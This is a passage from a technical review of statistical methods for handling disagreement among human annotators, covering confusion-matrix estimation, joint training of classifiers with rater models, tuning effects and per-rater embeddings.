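- Each group's average confusion matrix is invertible, so no row is a blend of the other rows. If nobody in a group can tell threats from insults, those two rows are identical and the condition fails.
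- In each group, the average probability of the correct label is higher than that of any particular wrong label. Individual raters may fall short of this.

The joint frequencies of the three groups' labels then determine each group's matrix up to the order of the classes, and the third assumption fixes the order. A rater's own matrix follows from how often that rater's labels co-occur with another group's. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates as the starting point for EM and prove that even one round of EM then comes close to the best accuracy any method could reach. Their proof assumes that items are assigned to raters at random and that errors depend only on the latent label, so it does not apply when the experts get the hard items.

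Estimating joint frequencies for three raters or groups takes a lot of labels. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, show that pairs of raters can be enough. Their method starts from the table of how often rater $j$ reports $l$ while rater $h$ reports $l'$ on the same item:

$$R_{jh}(l, l') = \sum_k \pi_k\, \theta^{(j)}_{kl}\, \theta^{(h)}_{kl'}.$$

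Pairs of raters carry less information than triples, so the raters have to be better. Recovering rater $j$'s matrix requires, for every class, a rater who shares items with rater $j$ and almost never gives that class's label to items from other classes. One well-trained rater can meet this requirement for all classes, and we don't need to know which rater it is. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters has some in common, which ensures that the good rater overlaps with everyone. A second theorem doesn't require a near-perfect rater. It requires two separate groups of raters whose members have sufficiently varied strengths. Every member of one group must share items with every member of the other, and each remaining rater must share items with at least one group member.

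Even when the matrices are identifiable, the fitting algorithm may not find them. In one experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues used trained classifiers as raters. When every classifier labelled every item of a four-class dataset, EM initialized with the majority vote mislabelled 2.9% of the items. When each classifier labelled a random half, it mislabelled 66.5%, although the majority vote alone mislabelled only 4.8%. On two datasets with two classes, its error rates were 48% and 75%. Given these error rates, it probably put nearly every item in one class. EM initialized with the pairwise estimates had error rates of 4.4%, 0.2% and 16.3% on the same three datasets. But on five sets of labels from online workers, the two initializations gave error rates within one percentage point of each other, so this failure may be rare with human ratings.

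### What an even split can mean

A confusion matrix assumes that each item has one correct label. When raters choose between two chatbot answers, there may be no correct choice, and a developer has to work out what makes up their disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* how little anonymous votes reveal about this.

In their model, each rater has a stable type, which covers lasting values, habits and ways of reading the instructions. A vote for answer A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and $m$ is the average vote a rater of a given type would cast if asked the same question many times. Sometimes a rater has no strict preference, because the answers tie or can't be compared. If the form demands a choice anyway, the model assumes that the rater tosses a fair coin. Three quantities describe a comparison:

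- $\mu$, the average of $m$ over all raters, is the overall lean towards A.
- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ between raters, is the persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the share of responses without a strict preference.

An anonymous forced vote favours A with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so such votes reveal $\mu$ and nothing else. An even split fits at least three very different situations:

| Situation | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Votes for A | Same rater reverses when asked again | Would abstain if allowed |
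|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie and has to pick | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Mixtures are possible too. A lean of $\mu$ is compatible with every combination that satisfies

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

With a 70/30 vote ($\mu = 0.4$), persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the responses could be hidden ties. A million more votes would measure $\mu$ more precisely without narrowing these ranges. The cause of the split matters because more votes will average out random error, but a stable division may call for different answers for different users, and a tie may call for a clearer question.

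The fair coin is an optimistic assumption, and without it even $\mu$ is uncertain. If everyone sees a tie and 70% of raters pick whichever answer appears first, the votes will look like a clear preference for that answer.

The theorem covers anonymous votes, and knowing who cast each vote helps a little. If a rater's vote on one comparison predicts their vote on another, at least some of the disagreement must be persistent, since random error wouldn't carry over. But a lack of correlation doesn't show that the disagreement is noise, because a stable division on one comparison may be unrelated to how people vote on the others.

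### The repeat test

Asking the same raters again measures persistent disagreement directly. Multiply two votes on the same comparison: the product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. For two different raters the product averages $\mu^2$, so they disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. If one rater votes twice, both votes come from the same $m$ and the product averages $m^2$. Over all raters, the average of $m^2$ is $\mu^2 + \tau$, because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Subtracting the two rates of disagreement gives

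$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose two raters disagree 48% of the time and raters reverse their own votes 18% of the time. The difference is 30 points, so $\tau = 0.60$. A 48% disagreement rate corresponds to a 60/40 split of votes, which has a total variance of 0.96. Stable differences between raters therefore account for about 63% of the variation, and random error and hidden ties account for the rest. By the inequality above, hidden ties make up at most 36% of responses.

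The derivation assumes that a rater's two votes are independent given the rater's type, but raters can remember their first vote and repeat it. If half the raters in the example did this, the reversal rate would drop from 18% to 9% and the estimate of $\tau$ would rise to 0.78. A longer gap between the two votes reduces this risk, but raters may change their minds in the meantime.

The test also needs more data than a single comparison usually has. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 repeats per comparison. But the formula also holds for averages over many comparisons, so a developer can estimate persistent disagreement across a whole dataset from one or two repeats of each comparison. With 1,000 repeats in total, an 18% reversal rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which adds an error of only about 0.024 to the estimate of $\tau$.

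### What other kinds of data can settle

Repeating a comparison can't distinguish random error from hidden ties, because both make a rater reverse their choice. Letting raters abstain measures the ties, but it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement is random error or a stable division between raters. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who has to decide for each comparison whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answer or ask for more information. With anonymous votes alone, the developer's choices were close to chance. Repeats identified the comparisons that called for personalising and abstentions identified those that called for more information, but both were needed to identify all three types. However, the abstention rate combines ties, refusals and answers that a rater finds impossible to compare.

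| Extra data | What they can determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Items shared between raters | relative severity or ability | errors common to all raters |
| The same rater asked twice | persistent disagreement | whether a stable difference is a bias or a defensible view |
| An option to abstain | the share of ties and refusals | random error or stable division among the rest |
| Items with known answers | error rates, including shared errors | items that have no agreed answer |
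| Rater background | a separate label for each group | disagreement within groups |

Of the data in this table, only known answers can reveal an error common to all raters. Wullschleger and colleagues cite earlier work that fits an item response model to items labelled by experts and then reuses its parameters on the remaining items. This works if the two sets are alike. If none of the comments with known answers contains a coded greeting, the check won't reveal that every rater misses the code. The experts may also share a bias.

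Using raters' background information takes no extra votes but relies on a strong assumption. *NUTMEG* extends MACE, in which a rater either gives the latent label or spams. It divides raters into groups, such as by gender or age, and gives each item a separate latent label for each group. It assumes that a rater who isn't spamming always gives their own group's label. When a rater disagrees with the majority, the model infers a real division between the groups if others in the rater's group disagree too. Otherwise, it is more likely to infer spam.

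In simulations with 150 raters and five labels per item, a fifth of the raters belonged to a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. *NUTMEG*'s estimates of rater competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As contested items became more common, MACE, Dawid-Skene and majority vote got more of the minority's labels wrong, while *NUTMEG* recovered most labels for both groups. But it overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. The simulated raters behaved exactly as the model assumes, which real groups don't.

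Smaller groups need many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. This is largely because many items are never assigned to a minority rater. With random assignment and five labels per item, about 17% of items get no label from a 30% minority, and 59% get none from a 10% minority. Even with 15 labels per item, about 21% would get none from the smaller group. Assigning some minority raters to every item would take far fewer labels than collecting more at random.

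On real ratings, classifiers trained on *NUTMEG*'s labels predicted each group's ratings of politeness better than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Many of the disagreements about offensiveness were over questions such as whether encouragement that includes a swear word is offensive, and demographic groups may not differ on such questions.

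### Preferences and biases in the same behaviour

Suppose a rater always chooses the longer answer, even when asked again. The repeats show that this pattern is stable, but not whether the rater values detail or mistakes length for quality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no further observation, whether of new items or repeats, could settle this. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows exactly how the person acts in every situation, every reward function remains possible, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

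A rater who picks longer answers may want long answers and choose well, want short answers and always choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and follow a fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two, even though they sound absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing the sign of both the rater's preferences and the planner, which turns preferences into choices, adds almost nothing to the program, so a set of preferences and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The explanation without preferences needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so its program is close to the shortest possible.

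An assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour rules these accounts out. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and the rater-aware models in the earlier sections contain several. The flipped labels are a small case of the sign reversal, and the assumption that raters are usually right rules them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of human wants and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, it has to record that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate, how large the effect is, and that it is a mistake. This step is weaker, and they state it only as a conjecture. Human behaviour is very complex, and the reasonable account might be the shortest way to produce it. A similar argument would seem to count against physics, where a bare list of events is always an alternative to simple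 laws and a starting state, yet physicists have done well by preferring simple theories. This objection doesn't rule out the sign reversal, but a single assumption can.

The practical question is how many assumptions a developer has to supply. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) says that the theorem does not justify radical scepticism. In his optimistic case, an algorithm can learn to distinguish biases from preferences from a few labelled examples, then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic case, the two are too entangled for a few examples to separate them, and the algorithm fails as soon as it moves beyond the labelled cases. He notes that anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's judgement, is formally very close to a matter of taste.

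A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would avoid a hole whatever they wanted, so their choice reveals nothing about their preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows where that reward is. But an observer must know the person is an optimist to interpret the choice correctly.

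Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Preferences should be the same in both, but many biases affect one more than the other, so differences between the two would point to biases. Raters who withdraw their own labels on review, as some did in *VariErr NLI*, provide this kind of evidence. The comparison still requires some assumptions, though fewer, because somebody has to decide that the second judgement is the better one.

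## Training a classifier and the rater model together

Most of the models described so far use only the ratings. But the text of a comment is also evidence about whether it is toxic, and developers usually want a classifier that can label new comments. The usual procedure is to aggregate the ratings into one label per item, then train a classifier on those labels. Joint training fits the classifier and the rater model at the same time, so the text helps correct the labels that the classifier learns from.

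### The item's features as an extra vote

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, developed a joint method for medical images. Radiologists often disagree about whether a suspicious region is cancer, and a biopsy is expensive and invasive. The method keeps the error rates of the Dawid-Skene model but changes the starting odds. In Dawid-Skene, every item starts from the same class prior. Here a classifier supplies a separate prior for each item. With two labels, 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic, the log-odds that item $i$ is toxic are

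$$\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \log\frac{f(x_i)}{1-f(x_i)} + \sum_{j \in J_i} \log\frac{\theta^{(j)}_{1,\,y_{ij}}}{\theta^{(j)}_{0,\,y_{ij}}},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability that the item is toxic. The classifier's term is simply added to the raters' terms, as if it were one more vote. If two raters who are each right 90% of the time disagree, their votes cancel out and the classifier's probability decides the label.

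The fitting procedure is EM again, except that the E-step uses this formula and the M-step also trains the classifier on the probabilities $q_i$.

Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 2,115 regions from mammograms with known biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, two good and three not much better than chance. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless region. The jointly trained classifier had an AUC of 0.905, against 0.884 for one trained on labels that had been aggregated first. Joint training improved the inferred labels more, raising their AUC from 0.921 to 0.972. The simulated radiologists made errors exactly as the model assumes, which favours both methods. On 75 breast lesions rated by four real radiologists, the jointly trained classifier had an AUC of 0.879, against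 0.828 for one trained on majority-vote labels. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of joint training from the benefit of weighting the raters.

The classifier's extra vote can also be wrong. In the earlier example where one expert outvoted two much weaker raters, the ratings alone gave odds of 12.7 to 1 that the comment was toxic. Suppose the comment is the friendly greeting with the coded number, and the classifier, which has learned that greetings are harmless, gives it a 5% probability of being toxic. That divides the odds by 19 and lowers the final probability to 40%. The expert's estimated accuracy then falls, because the model counts her label as a probable mistake.

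### Forward correction, step by step

EM is awkward with a neural network because every M-step involves training the network. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, describe the dilemma. If the error rates are updated after every small batch of items, each update has too little evidence behind it, but training the network to completion between updates takes far too long. Forward correction removes the alternation:

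1. The classifier computes a probability for each latent label of an item.
2. Multiplying these probabilities by a rater's confusion matrix gives the probability of each label that this rater might report.
3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label that the rater did report.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the classifier and the matrix together to reduce the loss.
5. After training, the developer discards the matrices and uses the classifier alone. (Other models, which predict individual raters, keep the rater part.)

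Written out, with $f_k(x_i)$ for the classifier's probability of class $k$ and $N$ for the number of labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in J_i} \log \sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}.$$

Suppose the classifier gives a comment a 20% probability of being toxic, and the rater is the strict one from the earlier example, who labels 95% of toxic comments and 50% of harmless ones "toxic". The predicted probability that this rater labels the comment "toxic" is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.59. If the rater chooses that label, the loss is −ln 0.59 = 0.53. Without the correction for rater bias, the loss would be −ln 0.20 = 1.61, and training would shift the classifier's prediction strongly towards the rater's label.

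The size of the push on the classifier's log-odds equals the gap between the classifier's probability and the probability that Bayes' rule gives after this one label. A "toxic" label from the strict rater raises the probability from 20% to 32%, a gap of 0.12, while a "not toxic" label would lower it from 20% to 2%.

| The strict rater's label | Predicted probability | Loss | Push with correction | Push without correction |
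|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.12 upwards | 0.80 upwards |
| not toxic | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.18 downwards | 0.20 downwards |

The correction nearly cancels the label that this rater overuses and leaves the informative one almost at full strength.

Forward correction scores each label separately, whereas EM multiplies the evidence from all the raters of an item. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, notes that separate scoring doesn't require raters to err independently once the latent label is fixed. If one rater copies another, the method still predicts each rater's labels correctly and doesn't become overconfident by combining them. However, it makes no direct use of agreement between raters, so it depends on informative features. If the classifier couldn't tell items apart at all, forward correction would learn only how often each rater uses each label,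 while Dawid-Skene could still estimate the raters' accuracies from how often they agree.

### Repairs to the basic method

Rodrigues and Pereira's crowd layer replaces the table of probabilities with an unconstrained matrix of weights $W_j$ for each rater, then uses softmax to convert the result back into probabilities. Ordinary gradient descent can train it, and it also works when the ratings are numbers. For film reviews rated from 1 to 10, the layer can be a single constant per rater, much like a severity. This network explained 39% of the variance in the true ratings, compared with 31% for one trained on the average rating.

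The crowd layer reached 83.2% accuracy on photographs of eight kinds of scene, with about 2.5 labels per photograph from online workers. EM with the same network reached 82.7%, training on Dawid-Skene labels reached 80.8%, and training on majority votes reached 76.7%. Training on correct labels would have given 90.0%. The crowd layer's advantage over aggregating the labels first was small, and EM achieved most of it.

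Rodrigues and Pereira start each rater's matrix of free weights as the identity, which would normally represent a perfect rater. After the softmax, however, even when the classifier is certain of the class, the predicted probability that the rater chooses it is only 73% with two classes and 23% with ten. Until the weights grow, training therefore pushes the classifier toward extreme probabilities, which may be one reason the crowd layer is often overconfident.

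**Errors that end up in the classifier.** A low loss doesn't show that the classifier and the matrices have divided the work correctly. Suppose there is one rater, who is right 80% of the time on both labels. All of these combinations predict the rater's labels equally well:

| Classifier's probability for the correct label | Rater's accuracy in the matrix | Sum of the matrix's diagonal |
|---|---|---|
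| 100% | 80% | 1.60 |
| 90% | 87.5% | 1.75 |
| 80% | 100% | 2.00 |

In the last row the matrix treats the rater as perfect, and the classifier has learned to imitate the rater's mistakes. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, rule this out by adding the sum of the diagonals (the trace) to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_j \sum_k \theta^{(j)}_{kk}.$$

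Minimising the trace makes the raters look as inaccurate as the data allow, so the matrices account for the raters' errors and the classifier doesn't learn them. Tanno and colleagues prove that, among solutions that fit the raters' labels perfectly, the one with the smallest trace has the true matrices. The proof requires that raters on average use each label more often for items of that class than for items of any other class. When simulated raters broke this condition, accuracy fell steeply. The penalty must also stay small, because the matrices become too diffuse once it outweighs the rest of the loss.

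Tanno and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with four simulated raters who were right 45% of the time on average. With one label per photograph, joint training with the penalty reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 76.3% without it, 56.0% for the better of two EM methods and 36.0% for a classifier trained on the raw labels. With labels from all four raters, the penalty raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.2% and halved the error in the estimated matrices. Most of the improvement in the classifier's accuracy therefore came from training by gradient descent, and very little from the penalty.

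Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) later proved in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that joint training can recover both the matrices and the classifier even when each rater has labelled only some of the items. They also derived two other penalties from the proof.

**Mistakes that many raters make.** With a separate matrix for each rater, the model has to learn a common confusion again for everyone, often from a handful of labels. CoNAL (common noise adaptation layers), which *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) introduced, adds one matrix that all raters share. The predicted label is a blend,

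$$(1-\kappa_{ij})\,\text{softmax}(W_j^{\top} f(x_i)) + \kappa_{ij}\,\text{softmax}(\overline{W}^{\top} f(x_i)),$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the shared matrix and $\kappa_{ij}$, which depends on both the item and the rater, is the weight on it. In experiments the shared matrix picked up the tendency to label city centres as streets and jazz as blues. However, *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) reports that the individual matrices tend to collapse onto the shared one, and then the model no longer distinguishes between raters. The shared matrix can't rescue a confusion that nearly everybody makes nearly every time either, because the classifier can simply learn the wrong label.

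A large network can memorise individual wrong labels, whatever rater model is added on top of it. *Annot-Mix* (2024) trains the network on blends of ratings instead of single ratings. One training example might combine 70% of one comment's features, rater and label with 30% of another's. The blends keep changing, which makes it harder for the network to memorise any one label.

**Too few labels.** Sometimes the whole dataset is small, as with a rare disease. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators*, first train the network on related tasks that have correct labels. In each round, they take a few items from one task, add labels from simulated error-prone raters, and run EM to estimate the raters' matrices and a typical point for each class in the network's feature space. The classifier assigns each new item to the nearest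 of these points, adjusted for how common the class is. They then measure its errors on correctly labelled items and adjust the network to reduce them, backpropagating through the EM steps, which all have exact formulas. The network therefore learns features that suit EM with few, unreliable labels. The method needs clean data from related tasks, though, and simulated mistakes that resemble the real ones.

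A confusion matrix can't represent errors that depend on the individual item, because it gives a rater the same chance of calling a dog a cat in a sharp photograph as in a dark one. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) generated wrong labels by degrading images and tables and having a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels failed in ways they hadn't when weak raters made errors at a similar rate. Neither method models individual raters, so the study shows only that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number.

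Wullschleger and colleagues address item-dependent errors by replacing a fixed matrix with CM-IRT, their model of rater ability, item difficulty and confusions. They first fit it to the ratings alone, then update the raters' abilities together with the classifier. An item's difficulty can shift during training, but only by an amount that the network predicts from the item's features. Training was unstable when the model used its fitted table of confusions, so they spread each rater's errors evenly over the wrong classes, which removed the part of CM-IRT that had helped most with lookalike animals.

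### Accuracy, calibration and memorised mistakes

Papers on joint training usually claim robustness to bad labels, which can mean that the classifier is accurate on a correctly labelled test set, that its confidence is well calibrated, or that it avoids memorising the wrong labels in its training data. Wullschleger and colleagues measured all three on the six datasets they had used to test label aggregation, training each classifier ten times. They also tried a curriculum that treats the classifier as a test-taker, estimating its ability during training and training it only on items within its current ability.

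| Training method | Lookalike animals | Music genres | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | CIFAR10H | CIFAR10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.798 | 0.635 | 0.688 | 0.682 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Vote shares | 0.790 | 0.663 | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.909 | 0.921 |
| Dawid-Skene labels | 0.819 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.680 | 0.884 | 0.905 |
| Crowd layer | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.705 | 0.687 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
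| CoNAL | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.709 | 0.694 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Annot-Mix | 0.814 | 0.695 | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.918 | 0.931 |
| CM-IRT, forward correction | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.702 | 0.680 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| CM-IRT, curriculum | 0.816 | 0.691 | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| Correct labels | 0.909 | 0.783 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.889 | 0.933 |

*F1 on test items with correct labels. The CM-IRT rows use the version without discrimination or guessing.*

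Annot-Mix beat majority vote on every dataset and had the best F1 overall, averaging 0.794 against majority vote's 0.767. About half of that gain is possible without a rater model, since training on vote shares, where a 6–4 vote counts as 60% instead of as a certain label, averaged 0.780. It is hard to say how much of the other half comes from modelling the raters, because Annot-Mix also mixes training examples, which can help an ordinary classifier, and the experiment didn't test a version without the raters.

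In the last row, classifiers trained on correct labels did no better than most of the others on the film reviews and the sentence pairs. Label quality didn't limit those classifiers, so the differences between methods on these two datasets are weak evidence of how well the methods handle bad raters. On CIFAR10H, classifiers trained on vote shares beat those trained on correct labels, probably because 51 votes per photograph also show which other class it resembles.

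Joint training did worst on calibration. Annot-Mix was less well calibrated than majority vote on four of the six datasets. On the film reviews, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for the three methods that aggregate first, 7 for CoNAL, 8 for Annot-Mix and 16 for the crowd layer. Only the simplest CM-IRT curriculum improved on majority vote in both F1 and calibration, and its improvement in calibration wasn't significant.

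To test memorisation, Wullschleger and colleagues chose 10% of the training items for music genres and sentence pairs, and shifted every label on each chosen item by the same amount. For example, if every rater had labelled a song jazz, all those labels might become metal. They then measured how closely each classifier reproduced the false labels. Only the same curriculum led to both less memorisation than majority vote and better probabilities on the test set, though the improvement in probabilities was again not significant. This is a harsh test of rater models, because the raters still agree with each other after the shift, so only an item's features could reveal that its labels are wrong. The result is therefore better evidence about errors that raters share than about careless or biased individuals.

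### How tuning changes the ranking

Wullschleger and colleagues didn't tune any of the methods. The crowd layer's F1 on the lookalike animals, 11 points below that of training on Dawid-Skene labels, shows why tuning matters. Every method has settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the strength of any penalty. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) measured how these settings affect 13 methods on 35 versions of five datasets. It tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and took 116,025 training runs in total.

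On a set of news articles, the crowd layer ranked first with default settings and fifth after tuning. Another method, MaDL, went from ninth to first. The trace penalty also did poorly with default settings and much better after tuning. Tuning one method and leaving the others at their defaults can therefore make almost any method look best.

Most earlier studies that tuned their settings used validation items with correct labels, which developers who rely on crowd labels usually lack. Herde and colleagues compared ways of choosing settings from noisy labels. One compares the classifier's predictions with the majority vote. Another tests how well the classifier and rater model together predict the raters' labels, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. Choosing the settings with the best average rank across several such measures worked almost as well as choosing them with correct labels.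 Even using the majority vote alone was much better than keeping the default settings.

However the researchers chose the settings, majority vote consistently ranked worst, while Annot-Mix, COIN-Net (which allows for unusual items) and one of the penalties from Ibrahim and colleagues' 2023 paper did well. Herde and colleagues scored only whether the top prediction was right, so nobody has yet shown whether tuning would also fix the poor calibration.

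### When to train jointly and when to aggregate first

The number of labels per item matters most. With one label per item, no two raters label the same item, so Dawid-Skene has no agreement to learn from. Herde and colleagues found that Dawid-Skene did exactly as well as majority vote on a version of the music data with one label per song. Joint training can still learn about the raters, because the classifier connects similar items that different people labelled.

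The gap can be large when the labels are also bad. Another version of the music data has at most two labels per song, with wrong labels kept over correct ones, so 72.5% of the labels are wrong. A classifier trained on Dawid-Skene labels was wrong on 73% of test songs, the crowd layer on 57%, and the trace penalty on 48%, all with settings chosen using noisy labels. Few real crowds are that bad, but a developer who can afford only one or two labels per item has good reason to train jointly.

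With about five labels per item, the advantage of joint training mostly disappears. In Wullschleger and colleagues' experiment on the lookalike animals, training on Dawid-Skene labels did at least as well as every jointly trained method and gave better-calibrated probabilities. Aggregating first also lets a developer inspect the inferred labels before training on them, and train a new classifier later without refitting the rater model. It is the better default when each item has several labels, when the features are weak, or when a later step relies on the classifier's probabilities.

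When the choice is unclear, a developer can try both and compare them on items with trusted labels. With 400 such items, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of two percentage points. A test set of that size is large enough to detect a failure like the crowd layer's on the lookalike animals, but too small to choose between methods that differ by a point or two.

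## Rater embeddings that predict individual labels

Joint training usually discards the model of the raters once the classifier is ready, but a developer who wants to predict how a particular rater would label an item needs to keep it. Predicting individual labels is also harder than predicting the majority label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that toxicity classifiers reach an AUC of 0.95 against majority labels, but only 0.73 when the test takes account of raters outside the majority.

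No model can predict raters perfectly, because raters sometimes contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens report that they do so 25% of the time. If that rate holds for yes-or-no questions, even a model that knew every rater's usual answer to every question would be right at most 85% of the time.

### One output head per rater

The most direct approach gives each rater a separate output. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built theirs on BERT, an early language model that turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. All raters share BERT, and each rater has a small classification layer, or head:

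$$p(y_{ij} \mid x_i) = \text{softmax}\big(W_j\, h(x_i) + b_j\big).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the text's vector, and $W_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights of rater $j$'s head. With two possible labels, each head has about 1,500 weights. Every label helps train the shared part of the model, but only Ana's labels train her head.

The first test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab and 18 raters, who had each labelled about 4,800 posts for hate speech. The heads predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.632. Training a separate copy of BERT on each rater's labels gave an F1 of 0.609 and took seven times as long. The majority vote of all 18 heads matched the raters' majority label better than a classifier trained on majority labels did (0.595 against 0.573).

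Heads do badly when their raters have labelled few examples. In a second dataset, 82 raters marked which emotions a Reddit post expressed. Some had never marked a given emotion in the training data, so their heads couldn't learn to recognise it. The heads' vote did worse than the ordinary classifier on four of the six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani's team removed the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four of the six, though the differences were mostly within the variation between runs.

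One remedy is for raters to share heads. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and trains one model per group. It reports better results than either majority vote or a separate model for each rater, and uses less compute than separate models.

### One learned vector per rater

A rater embedding is a learned vector that stands for one rater, while all raters share the rest of the network. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, give each rater two vectors. The annotator embedding belongs to the rater alone, and the annotation embedding summarises the labels that the rater has given. To predict what rater $j$ would say about item $i$, the model takes these steps:

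1. Look up the annotator embedding $e_j$, which has the same length as the network's word vectors.
2. Look up a learned vector for every label that the rater gave to other training items, and average them. The average is the annotation embedding $u_j$.
3. Average the word vectors of the text to get a sentence vector $s_i$.
4. Compute a weight for each of the rater's two vectors. For the annotator embedding it is $g_{ij} = (W_s s_i)^\top (W_a e_j)$, where $W_s$ and $W_a$ are learned matrices. The annotation embedding has a similar weight, with its own matrix in place of $W_a$.
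5. Multiply each vector by its weight and add both to the vector of a marker that opens the text.
6. Run the whole sequence through the network and predict the label from the output at that marker.

Training treats each label as a separate example, so one text can appear several times with different raters and different answers.

The weight in step 4 controls how much the rater matters for a given text. Suppose that after multiplication by the matrices, Ben's vector is (2, 1) and the vector for a comment about a referee is (1, 0.5). The weight is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so Ben's annotator embedding has a strong effect on the prediction. If the vector for a comment about kick-off times is (0.5, −1), the weight is zero and his embedding has no effect. The weight can also be negative, which reverses the embedding.

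Deng and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets. The table gives the accuracy of BERT base, the smaller version of BERT, on the five datasets with more than 50 raters.

| Task | Raters | Labels per rater | Text only | ID pasted into the text | Annotator embedding | Annotation embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1% | 39.2% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 64.6% |
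| Emotions | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0% | 60.9% | 70.0% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| Which text is funnier | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3% | 52.1% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 75.1% | 64.8% | 75.7% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Sentence inference | 496 | 24 | 40.8% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% |

At the time, these were large gains on sentiment and emotions for less than 1% more parameters, but the gain on offensive tweets was under two points. Pasting the rater's ID into the text lowered accuracy on four of the five tasks by 2 to 10 points.

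AART (annotator-aware representations for texts) adds the rater's vector after the network has processed the text, not before. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, designed it for crowds in which many people label only a few items. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_j \lVert e_j \rVert + \alpha \sum_{j,j'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}(j, j').$$

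The first part measures errors in predicting the raters' labels. The second keeps the vectors short, so a rater with few labels stays close to the prediction from the text alone. The third, a contrastive loss, pulls two raters' vectors together when they gave an item the same label and pushes them apart when they didn't.

Mokhberian and colleagues tested whether AART works for occasional raters by computing F1 separately for each rater and averaging the results, so that someone with 20 labels counts as much as someone with 2,000. On the offensive tweets, AART scored 0.697 and separate heads scored 0.619, which was worse than the 0.668 of an ordinary classifier that was trained on majority votes and ignored individual raters. On an irony dataset where everyone had labelled about 200 items, AART and the heads scored about the same when every label counted equally (0.662 and 0.668).

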